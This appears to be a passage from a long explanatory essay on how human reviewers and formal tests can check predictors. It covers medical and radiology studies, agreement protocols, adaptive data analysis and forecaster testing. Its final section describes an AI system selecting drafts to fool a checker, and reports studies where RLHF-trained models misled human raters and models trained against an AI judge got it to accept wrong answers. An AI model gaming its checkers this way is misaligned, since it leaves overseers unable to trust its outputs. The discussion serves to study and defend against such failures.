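Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs, including pulse and haemoglobin level. The doctors' judgment was the decision to admit a patient or send them home. An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

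By this standard, the doctors did worse than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. Raising the cut-off to 7 increased accuracy to 79% but missed 27% of the adverse outcomes.

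The doctors nevertheless knew something that the nine inputs did not contain. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' two decisions could change the number of errors in only 44. In each of those pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. They had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome in 42 of the 44 pairs. Without extra information, this would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. With only 100 pairs, the doctors were right in five of the six that mattered, which is weak evidence (p = 0.061).

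The result covers only those nine inputs, and a hospital could record more. For example, the score ignores blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A predictor with more inputs might capture some of what the doctors knew.

Admission may also affect the recorded outcome, because a patient who is at home cannot receive urgent hospital treatment without coming back. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited in their data, since readmissions are visible and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on treatment. But their test does not account for judgments that change outcomes.

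### Cases that look alike to a class of models

Exact matches quickly become rare as inputs are added. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), reports that the nine inputs divided 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. If the file includes a scan, probably no two patients match.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen class of models F cannot tell apart, even if their files differ. They call a group S *α-indistinguishable* if every model f in F satisfies

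| Cov( f(X), Y ) | ≤ α within S

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that every model's predictions are at most weakly related to outcomes inside the group. The next step is to check whether the human judgment is related to those outcomes.

For yes-or-no judgments, this covariance determines a test's advantage. If a predictor gives everyone in the group the group's average outcome, and the test accepts when the outcome matches the person's judgment, the difference between the test's two acceptance rates is 2 · Cov(Y, Ŷ). In the hidden-fact example, the covariance between survival and z is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, which gives the advantage of 0.4 found above.

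To use the judgment, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line within each group that predicts the outcome from what the person said. They prove that, for every model f in F,

squared error of the line + 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of f + 2α

The guaranteed improvement is the square of the test's advantage, minus 2α. For the hidden fact, that square is 0.4² = 0.16, and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09 once the predictions use z. If the person's judgment is unrelated to the outcome, the line is flat and the method makes no use of the judgment.

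Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms as the class F. The task was to diagnose atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists performed about as well as the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis in the same 148 patients, and the reported percentages imply that 106 of these had it and 42 did not. The last column gives the advantage of the test "the correct answer matches this reader's diagnosis" within the group:

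| Reader | Atelectasis recognised (of 106) | Absence recognised (of 42) | Total correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 0.11 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 0.08 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 0.05 |

All three radiologists could partly distinguish between patients whom the algorithms treated alike. However, replacing the algorithms' diagnoses with theirs would hardly have improved accuracy, because the radiologists also missed real cases. Their readings are more useful as evidence for adjusting a probability.

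The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so outside knowledge cannot explain this result. They could see something in the images that the eight algorithms did not use, and a better algorithm might learn it. Alur and colleagues point out that if F contained every function that a circuit up to some size can compute, and people were subject to the same limit, any judgment that no member of F reproduced would have to use information missing from the inputs. But for circuits as large as a brain, learning the groups would probably run into the data problem described earlier. With a smaller class, an informative judgment could reflect either extra knowledge or a better rule.

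A second experiment used a much larger class. People looked at photos of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The class F contained all decision trees with up to five levels of questions about 33 recorded features, such as the number of people. A predictor that no such tree could substantially improve was right 72.2% of the time, while the best set of human judges was right 67.3% of the time. Even so, the human guesses were related to the outcome within every group of photos that the trees could not separate. The judges saw the whole photo, so they had information beyond the 33 features.

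In the hospital data, Alur and colleagues used trees with up to three levels, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, but using them in every group lowered the squared error on 724 new patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consulting doctors selectively made more difference. One policy asked them about only one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients with no adverse outcome, it cut the share admitted unnecessarily from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it also lowered the share admitted among patients who did have one, from 99.7% to 97.4%, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect.

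All of these methods require recorded human judgments and true outcomes for the same cases. The judgments must not have affected the outcomes, and future cases must resemble the recorded ones. Hospitals can sometimes provide such data, but Wei Dai's objection about questions with no known right answers applies too.

### Adding the person's judgment to the file

If experts know something useful, the obvious remedy is to ask them before predicting and add their answer to the file. In the hidden-fact example, the doctor notes z for every patient, and the predictor can then predict 0.9 for patients with z and 0.1 for the rest. Simulated outcomes now match z 90% of the time, as real ones do, and the doctor's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.

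This restores the original guarantee for the longer file. The test "the outcome matches z" now depends only on recorded information and the outcome, so a designer can include it in the class and the correction loop can use it. It also requires a human judgment for every case, both in the training data and whenever someone uses the predictor.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah extend their theorem from numerical input to free text, such as a doctor's notes, provided that a model can turn the text into a prediction that no linear adjustment would noticeably improve. The bound then includes an extra error term for any improvement such an adjustment could still make.

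However, the remedy covers only what the person states. Suppose the doctor records z for a randomly chosen half of the patients and forgets to record it for the rest. The predictor has to give 0.5 to the patients without a note, so the doctor, who still knows z, keeps an advantage of 0.4 on that half, or 0.2 overall. To reduce her overall advantage to 0.05, she would have to record z for seven patients out of eight.

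Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A doctor may sense from a patient's reaction to touch that something is wrong without being able to explain why. She can convey part of this with a summary judgment such as "likely to survive", but that may not show how sure she is. She may also notice something only after she sees a prediction that looks wrong. Her judgment may then partly reflect the prediction, which raises separate problems. And a note from one doctor leaves out what a nurse or a second doctor might know.

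### Exchanging predictions

In an agreement protocol, the person and the model respond to each other's predictions until the predictions are close. Neither has to share the underlying information. In the hidden-fact example, the model starts with 0.5. For a patient with z, the doctor replies 0.9, and doesn't need to be able to name z. The model has learned from earlier cases that patients who get this reply survive 90% of the time, so it moves to 0.9.

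The idea goes back to a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns two people who start from the same correct beliefs about how the world works, make different observations, and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people reach approximate agreement after a limited number of messages, however complicated the subject. But nobody can update perfectly by Bayes' rule about real patients.

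Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace this requirement with a weaker one called *conversation calibration*. Cases arrive one a day, and the person and the model take turns predicting an outcome y between 0 and 1. Once they agree, they learn the true outcome. Let pₖ be the prediction in round k and pₖ₋₁ the other party's prediction just before it. The speaker is conversation calibrated if, for every pair of values v and v′,

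the average of y over the days when pₖ = v and pₖ₋₁ = v′ is equal to v

For example, on the days when the model has just given 0.5 and the doctor replies 0.9, 90% of the patients must survive. A perfect Bayesian satisfies this condition, but people who ignore most of the conversation can satisfy it too, because it depends only on the last two numbers.

If both parties meet the condition, then over a long enough run of days they come within ε of each other in at most

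K = 1 / (ε²δ)

rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. The reason is similar to the reason the correction loop stops. When a calibrated speaker moves at least ε away from the previous prediction, the average squared error on those days falls by at least ε². If more than a fraction δ of days are still unresolved, each round lowers the overall average by more than ε²δ, and it cannot fall by more than 1 in total. Disagreement therefore pays off, since longer conversations end in more accurate predictions.

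With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, far more than a doctor would tolerate, although the hidden-fact conversation needs only three. If the parties exchange only recommended actions, such as "admit" or "discharge", and meet a matching calibration condition, the limit drops to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Agreement then means that each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best. The guarantee covers most cases in a long sequence, but it covers a single case with high probability only if both parties are perfect Bayesians with the same correct starting beliefs.

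Collina and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that makes any predictive model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it talks to, so the remaining assumption is about the person.

### When agreement is not enough

Conversation calibration does not force people to reveal what they know. Suppose the doctor knows z but always says 0.5. Half the patients survive, so her predictions are calibrated, and she and the model agree immediately. Her test still has an advantage of 0.4.

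*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger condition, called no *conversation swap regret*, that rules this out. Each party chooses a class of rules that use its own information. On the days when a party says v and the other has just said v′, its squared error must be no higher than that of the best rule in its class. If the doctor's class includes "0.9 with z and 0.1 without", always saying 0.5 breaks the condition, because her squared error is 0.25 and the rule's is 0.09.

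A predictor and a checker can agree on a poor prediction even when neither hides anything. Suppose patients recover if they have exactly one of two genes, and half of all patients have each gene, independently. The model has data on one gene and the doctor on the other. Knowing only one gene does not change the probability of recovery, so both predict 0.5 and the conversation ends, although together they could have predicted every outcome correctly. The doctor cannot find a fault in this prediction, but a colleague who knew both genes could, with an advantage of 0.5.

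*Collaborative Prediction* excludes such cases by adding a "weak learning" condition. The condition concerns a joint class of rules that can use everyone's information. If some rule in this class beats a constant prediction, then at least one party must have a rule that uses only their own information and also beats the constant prediction, at least slightly. When this holds and neither party has conversation swap regret, a sufficiently long exchange does about as well, on average, as the best rule in the joint class. Linear rules of limited size, which add up contributions from each piece of information, satisfy the condition. The two-gene example violates it because the genes matter only in combination.

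Collina and colleagues also show that the back-and-forth can be necessary. They construct a case where the best predictions from each party's information, and from both together, are all linear, but no way of combining the two separate predictions matches the joint prediction. Giving a model a single human prediction can therefore lose information that a longer exchange would recover.

### Whether people meet the condition

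No experiment appears to have tested directly whether people are conversation calibrated. Such a test would require many conversations with recorded predictions and outcomes, because the condition applies to every combination of two successive predictions. If predictions are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 121 combinations in each round.

The closest test of the protocol used AI agents. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, gave two language-model agents different halves of a maze map and had them exchange messages about the next move. For three of the four models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program to correct the stated probabilities, using the current and previous messages and the right answers for 100 mazes. On 30 new mazes, the correction at least doubled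 the average success rate after four rounds. For one model, much of the gain came from the fact that the right move in these mazes is down or to the right 97% of the time.

A similar correction could help with people. If an overconfident doctor says 0.99 when patients survive 90% of the time, a program with enough past cases can correct her 0.99 to 0.9. Shi and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that such a correction also works for someone whose answers drift towards the previous speaker's, as long as different beliefs still produce different answers. If the doctor just repeats the model's number, the program can't recover her own belief from it.

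Experiments on how people respond to AI advice suggest that some correction would be necessary. In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people estimated from photos of faces the chance that each person was over 21. An AI system then labelled the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved most when the advice contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and less when they had been unsure. Someone who applied Bayes' rule with a fixed view of the AI's reliability would tend to do the opposite, since a belief close to 0 or 1 takes strong evidence to shift. This suggests that it is unsafe to assume people update like Bayesians. It doesn't settle whether they are calibrated, because calibration compares their final estimates with outcomes.

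Kovach and colleagues also describe earlier work in which radiologists gave AI advice too little weight and did not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The second mistake matters when a doctor and a model exchange predictions based on the same scan, because the doctor should not count that scan twice.

People also err in different directions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, analysed how people judged news stories when they could see an AI system's verdict and earlier users' judgments. The AI was more accurate than the users, but most of them gave it too little weight and never followed its verdict without other support. A minority gave it so much weight that they followed it whatever their own impression. A correction fitted to the average user would suit neither group, so a hospital would probably need a separate record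 of predictions and outcomes for each doctor. Even that record would not show what doctors who always follow the model had privately noticed.

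## Checkers who choose their next test after seeing results

The reviewers so far mostly choose a test before opening a file, but real reviewers react to what they find. They ask for a patient's age and then decide what to ask next, try the program on a patient they have made up, or go back to the same files to follow up a suspicion. Follow-up questions about one file make a guarantee only slightly harder to provide. Trying the program on invented patients can make it enormously harder, and going back to the same files can make chance patterns look like real faults.

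### Follow-up questions within one review

A reviewer who chooses each question based on earlier answers still accepts or rejects each file, so the whole strategy is a single test. The usual guarantee covers that test if the class contains it, but it isn't enough for the class to contain each question separately. The reviewer who rejected the files of everyone under 60 without reading them, and asked only whether the older patients had survived, combined two harmless tests into one that exposed the predictor.

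Adding whole strategies makes the class much larger, but the number of files the builder needs grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. Suppose each file holds 20 yes-or-no facts, one of which is the outcome. A reviewer who always reads the same three facts and applies some rule to them has 1,140 × 2⁸, or about 290,000, tests to choose from. If the reviewer can choose the second fact after seeing the first, and the third after seeing the first two, there are at most 20⁷ × 2⁸, or about 330 billion, strategies, but the builder needs slightly less than twice as many files.

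Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate judge already chose each bit after seeing earlier results. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's limit on false acceptances also holds when the questions depend on the dialogue.

### Trying the program on invented patients

A doctor might take a real file, change "non-smoker" to "smoker", and ask the program for a new estimate. To withstand tests that make such queries, a predictor may have to be far larger, and the reason lies in the correction loop. Each correction adds the successful test to the predictor. If the test itself consults the predictor, the new version has to contain copies of the old one, because a circuit needs a separate copy for each query. For tests of size s that make q queries, Dwork and colleagues bound the size sₜ of the predictor after t corrections by

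without queries: sₜ₊₁ ≤ sₜ + 3s

with q queries: sₜ₊₁ ≤ (2q + 1) sₜ + 3s

Over the whole loop, the additions in the first line give the earlier bound of O(s/ε²), and the multiplications in the second give s · q^O(1/ε²). At a tolerance of 0.1, the loop makes at most 133 corrections. The predictor then needs at most about 400 times as many gates as one test if the tests make no queries, and at most about 10⁶⁴ times as many if each test makes a single query.

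A predictor that must withstand tests that read its code can be much smaller than one that must withstand tests that run it. If the size of a test grows no faster than roughly the square root of the length of the code, a predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) is enough. Running a program takes at least as much work as the program is long, so tests that run the predictor grow as it grows, and larger tests in turn require a larger predictor. However, a person who reads code by turning to whichever page the last one mentions is not a small circuit, because a circuit needs a wire to every page it might open.

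The multiplying bound is not just a weakness of this construction, because Dwork and colleagues show that some outcomes require the predictor to do a lot of computation. Their example is counting cliques, which are groups in which everyone knows everyone else. To count the cliques of three in a network, you can go through each person in turn, count the pairs of their acquaintances who know each other, add up the counts and divide by three. Among four people who all know each other, each person contributes three pairs, so the total is 12 and there are four cliques of three. The same method works for larger cliques, so anyone who can ask for counts of one size can easily check a count of the next size up.

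The proof uses this to build a series of tests. The first checks the predictor's answers about the smallest cliques directly, and each later test checks the next size up by querying the predictor about cliques one size smaller. Each test takes only about n³ steps for a network of n people, but a predictor that passes them all must be right about every size, including the largest. With k tests and a tolerance of 1/(100k), the predictor must in effect count cliques of size k.

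This makes the predictor computationally demanding only if counting large cliques is hard, meaning that the time required is n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. To support this assumption, Dwork and colleagues cite work showing that a fast enough way to detect cliques would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many three-part logical conditions at once, takes exponential time. A fast enough way to count cliques would disprove #ETH, the corresponding conjecture about counting solutions.

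*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had independently disproved ETH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a version of its proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

This does not overturn the lower bound. ETH implies that no fast method for cliques exists, but that could still be true if ETH is false. A faster way to decide whether a solution exists also does not automatically give a faster way to count solutions, which is what #ETH concerns. The assumption about cliques is still unproven, and without ETH there is one less reason to believe it. In practice nothing has changed yet, since Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables.

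Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound from the milder assumption that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no fast randomised method. This assumption could also hold if ETH is false. However, the bound applies only when the tolerance is very small and nobody could compute the outcomes efficiently.

Both lower bounds concern specially constructed outcomes, and a real disease may be far easier to predict. But the difficulty of satisfying these checkers is good for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch faults. Dwork and colleagues argue from it that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the program.

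### Going back to the same files

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 patient files in which survival is a coin toss. Each file contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts that have nothing to do with survival. The reviewer counts how often each fact matches survival, reverses the facts that match less than half the time, and then predicts each patient's survival by a majority vote of all 1,000 facts. This rule gets about 79% of those files right but only 50% of new ones.

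If the reviewer had fixed all 1,001 tests in advance, there would have been less than a 5% chance that any of them was off by more than 7.3 percentage points. The last test was off by 29 points because the reviewer built it from chance patterns in the sample. The usual calculation adds up the chance of a misleading result over every test. Here it would have to include all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ majority votes the reviewer might have ended up with.

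Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They point out that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before collecting data, whereas in practice analysts base later hypotheses on earlier results from shared data.

The builder of a predictor has the same problem, because each round of the correction loop tests a predictor that earlier rounds shaped using the same files. Dwork and colleagues suggest a simple fix, collecting fresh files for every round. The total number of files needed then grows with 1/ε⁴. The estimates in earlier sections grew with 1/ε², but they covered only a single round. With 10,000 tests and a tolerance of 0.05, the loop may need 534 rounds of about 3,800 files each, or roughly two million files in total.

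To see what adaptivity itself costs, suppose a reviewer wants to run 10,000 tests and to have 95% confidence that every measured acceptance rate is within 0.05 of the true one. If the reviewer fixes the tests in advance, they can all use the same files. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives

n = ln(2k/β) / (2α²)

where k is the number of tests, α the accuracy and β the permitted chance of any failure. With k = 10,000 and α = β = 0.05, this is about 2,580 files. If each test depends on earlier results and gets its own fresh files, the total is 10,000 times as many, or 25.8 million.

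A solution that needs fewer files is to put software between the reviewer and the files. The reviewer proposes a test, and the software replies only "fault" or "no fault". If it stops after its tenth "fault", there are about 3 × 10³³ possible histories of replies. Each history leads to one next test, so the reviewer could reach at most about 3 × 10³⁷ tests. Using that number for k in the formula gives about 18,000 files.

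The software could instead return the measured rate plus random noise. Changing one file out of n shifts a rate by at most 1/n, so with noise of about size α, each reply reveals very little about any one file. Over k replies, these small leaks add up like a random walk, to about √k/(nα). Keeping the total below α takes about √k/α² files.

| How the reviewer chooses 10,000 tests | Files needed |
|---|---|
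| All fixed in advance | 2,580 |
| Adaptively, at most ten "fault" replies | 18,000 |
| Adaptively, noisy numerical replies | 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| Adaptively, fresh files for each test | 25.8 million |

The noisy method borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. A reply that reveals little about any one file also makes it hard for the reviewer to fit their next test to chance patterns in the sample. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave the best bounds then known for such methods.

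Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had shown that n files can support a number of adaptive tests exponential in n, but their method may need an impractical amount of computation when each file contains many facts. Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman then proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen tests, which matches the square root in the formula above.

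A person reading through a stack of files has no such software in the way, so they see every outcome exactly and can base their next idea on any coincidence. This doesn't weaken a valid guarantee that reviewers will find no fault, because the guarantee covers the whole population of cases, and a pattern that exists only in the stack doesn't help with new files. But it does make the reviewer's alarms unreliable, so a hospital that wants to act on them should keep some files back and use them only to check suspicions that arose elsewhere.

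### Forecasters who know the test

Economists' results on how to test forecasters suggest that using a fixed, announced test is a weakness, although adaptivity has so far looked like a drawback.

Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain each day, and after some number of days a test passes or fails the forecaster based on the forecasts and the weather. A reasonable test should rarely fail someone who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass any such test. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then some method of choosing forecasts at random passes with at least 95% probability on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

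For example, suppose a forecaster passes a one-day test by giving rain a chance of at least 50% before a wet day, or less than 50% before a dry one. Someone who knows the true chance passes at least half the time, and exactly half when the true chance is 50%. An ignorant forecaster who always says 60% fails on every dry day. But one who tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 60% passes half the time whatever the weather, which equals the expert's worst case.

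The general proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature moves first by choosing a process for generating the weather, and the forecaster learns what it is, the forecaster can announce the true probabilities and pass with 95% probability. A minimax theorem shows that, in certain games, a player who may randomise does as well moving first as moving second. The forecaster can therefore choose a randomised method before nature moves and still have a 95% chance of passing.

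The argument requires a forecaster who knows the test, can randomise, and has unlimited computing power. The test must reach a verdict after a finite number of days, and it must pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever process produces the weather. In 2008 Shmaya showed that a forecaster can still game a test with unlimited time if the test uses only the forecasts and the weather.

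Some tests are easy to fool even without the theorem. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes one that passes a forecaster if the weather that occurred was more likely under their forecast than under a fixed benchmark. Suppose the benchmark treats three days of weather as three fair coin tosses, so each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1/8. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and give the other seven 1/7 each. They fail only if the sequence they picked occurs. The chance of that is one in eight for three days and about one in a thousand for ten. But an expert who correctly reports that the weather is a coin toss always fails, because their forecast gives every sequence the same probability as the benchmark does.

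Sandroni's theorem does not carry over directly to outcome indistinguishability. Dwork and colleagues explain that the ignorant forecaster competes only with whichever process has the lowest chance of passing, while a predictor has to match the real outcomes. If 60% of patients survive, a predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival fails the test "survived", so the builder needs real data. In both settings, though, someone who knows the tests can prepare for exactly those tests. The correction loop corrected only for its tests and stopped with predictions that were 17 points too high for older patients.

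### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

The conditions of the theorem suggest ways to avoid its conclusion. One is to rule out some kinds of weather. Suppose everyone knows that it rains with the same probability every day, and that this probability is one of 100 well-separated values. The forecaster has to name one. After a long enough record, a test can reject all the wrong values, and an ignorant forecaster has only a 1% chance of guessing right.

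Pomatto generalizes this. Testing is possible exactly when some average of the permitted processes is far from every one of them. In the example, the average of the 100 processes is a poor match for each. The best test then compares forecasters with an outsider who doesn't know which process is at work and predicts from such an average. It passes those whose predictions fit the data better than the outsider's.

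This is encouraging for the medical board, because patients who arrive in random order are a much narrower case than arbitrary weather. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for sequences in which order carries no information and proves that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it. A tester can also use their own beliefs about which processes are likely. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that such a tester can usually tell informed from uninformed experts, but will reject some informed ones.

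Another way to avoid being fooled is to ask the forecaster about things that did not happen. After a wet Monday, the tester could ask what the forecast for Tuesday would have been if Monday had been dry. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that if no processes are ruled out, a test that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true process must use such predictions to avoid being fooled. Asking the doctor about an invented patient is the same type of question, which is consistent with how hard it is to withstand queries.

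In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that uses the forecaster's whole theory, including its predictions for weather that never occurs. Any random method the forecaster uses fails this test on some sequences of weather. The minimax argument fails because the test can reject a theory after finitely many days but never finally accepts one, so a small change in nature's strategy can cause a sudden drop in the chance of passing.

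For any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant forecaster can still arrange to pass with high probability if the real process is on the list. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

The possibility of failure can still matter to someone selling forecasts. Suppose a vendor earns 1 for submitting a theory and loses 10 if the theory fails the test. An expert with a 5% chance of failing expects to gain 0.5. If the test can be fooled, a vendor who knows nothing can expect the same gain. If it can't, the ignorant vendor may face a 95% chance of failing, and so an expected loss of 8.5. Vendors who judge by the worst case will then stay away, but less pessimistic ones might still take the deal.

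### Forecasters with limited computing power

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, keep the announced test but limit the forecaster's computing power. They first show that a tester with somewhat more computing power can beat the forecaster. The tester simulates the forecaster and builds a sequence by choosing, for each day, weather the forecaster considered no more than 50% likely. The forecaster therefore gives ten days of this weather a probability of at most 1/1,024. If the sequence then occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it a very low probability. An expert who knows the true process is very unlikely to fail, because the sequence would have to occur after they had correctly judged it very unlikely.

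That is little help to people who oversee a system they cannot simulate. A second test from Fortnow and Vohra needs much less computing power than the forecaster. The weather sequence encodes a number, followed by what may be its prime factors. The test fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below ε. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give the right factors at least that probability for every number. Sampling repeatedly from the forecasts would then reveal the factors, which would be a fast method of factoring, and Fortnow and Vohra considered such a method unlikely to exist.

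The tester succeeds here because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633, for example, is faster than finding those factors from the product. A third test extends this to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory by making the forecaster act as the prover in an interactive proof.

These results show that a weak checker with a fixed, announced test can still defeat a much stronger party when right answers are easy to recognise and hard to produce. They do not show that an ordinary medical predictor would be hard to fake, because patients' outcomes, like the weather, do not encode factorisations.

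### When it helps to be unpredictable

A tester could also keep the choice of test secret until the forecasts are in. This offers limited protection if the forecaster knows the odds of each test, because a random choice among tests amounts to one announced test that passes people with some probability, and the minimax argument applies again. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, for random tests that use only the forecasts and the weather and always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can still be very likely to pass whatever the weather sequence.

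They also prove that, in one example, the tester almost always draws a test that the forecaster would fail on some sequences of weather. Both results hold, though they seem opposed, because those sequences differ from test to test and the weather doesn't depend on which test is drawn. The forecaster would be likely to fail only if the weather were chosen with knowledge of the test.

Keeping the odds secret is more useful, because no forecaster can prepare for all such tests at once. But a developer may still learn which checks a reviewer tends to make by training a predictor on the reviewer's past verdicts.

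Unpredictability helps most when the system being judged has to commit to its answer before the tests are chosen and cannot satisfy all of them. The conference organiser, for example, has 100 requirements and time for 20 checks. If the organiser announces which 20 in advance, a model can satisfy those and ignore the rest. If the organiser instead makes 20 random draws after receiving the schedule, and carries out each check correctly, a schedule that violates 30 requirements passes less than once in 1,000 times. Random checks therefore defend well against widespread neglect, but still poorly against a single hidden fault.

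Choosing at random among the tests in the class doesn't help against a predictor that withstands all of them, as the bound for inconsistent reviewers showed. Randomness in the verdict is worse, because a reviewer who chooses the right test but reverses its answer 20% of the time keeps only 60% of the test's advantage and needs nearly three times as many files to notice the same fault.

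## Checkers influenced by what they judge

The output under review can affect what reviewers count as a fault, as well as which questions they ask. A doctor who sees "90% chance of survival" at the top of a file may read the rest less critically, and a fluent argument can make someone more confident in a false conclusion.

A guarantee can still hold under this kind of influence. Suppose a reviewer approves every file with an estimate of at least 0.8 without reading it, and approves other files only if the patient survived. This rule determines a verdict from a file, an estimate and an outcome, so it is a test, and a designer can include it in a class of tests that see the estimates. The reviewer's advantage is then at most ε. Real and simulated files carry the same estimates, so a high estimate makes the reviewer equally lenient with both. A reviewer who approves everything has no advantage,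 which supports the claim that reviewers will find no fault, but such a reviewer is useless to anyone who relies on reviewers to catch faults.

An output's influence on the reviewer causes trouble when someone has optimized the output for the reviewer's reaction, when the output changes the outcome it predicts, or when it changes how the reviewer judges later cases.

### Selecting answers for approval

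Suppose a checker approves 5% of the false answers in an ordinary sample. On one hard question, every answer the AI system can produce is false. If the system submits one at random, the checker has a 5% chance of approving it. Now suppose the system drafts 50 answers, predicts the checker's verdict on each, and submits one that the checker would approve if there is one. If each draft independently has a 5% chance of being an answer that the checker would approve, the chance that at least one of them gets through is

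1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The checker applies the same test as before but now misses 92% of false answers to questions like this. With ten drafts, it misses 40%. The original 5% miss rate depended on the sample of answers as well as the checker, and selection changed that sample.

This assumes that the checker would make the same mistake about the same answer every time. If the checker instead misses 5% of false answers through random lapses of attention, every false draft is equally likely to get through, and selecting among drafts gains nothing. For the same reason, selection doesn't help against the conference organiser who draws a random requirement after receiving the schedule. Selection also cannot push false acceptances above the limit that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc derive, because that limit holds for every answer a model could give. It can, however, push detection below a rate measured in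 an experiment.

Selection can also do some good. Suppose that 10% of the drafts for another question are right, and that the checker approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A randomly chosen draft has a 9.5% chance of being right and approved, and a 4.5% chance of being wrong and approved. If a system generates 50 drafts and submits a random one from those the checker approves, it will nearly always have something to submit, and its answer will be right 68% of the time. Users get many more right answers, but the chance that they receive an approved wrong answer also rises from 4.5% to 32%, because the checker now approves practically every wrong answer the system submits.

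Training on human approval can have a similar effect, because it makes outputs that people approve of more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's ratings. One small model was trained to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval, which for programs meant passing two simple tests of the kind that people tended to write. Then 35 people judged answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each.

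Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. When the reward was learned from ratings of the same kind of question, people approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. When it was learned from general chatbot preferences, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase.

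The models were tiny by current standards, and three minutes is not long enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can make errors harder to catch, but it does not show how much harder a careful reviewer of a current system would find them to catch. AI judges are vulnerable too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models were trained against a fixed AI judge. Late in two of the training runs, the judge accepted more than 99% of their complete wrong answers.

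### Explanations and single advisers

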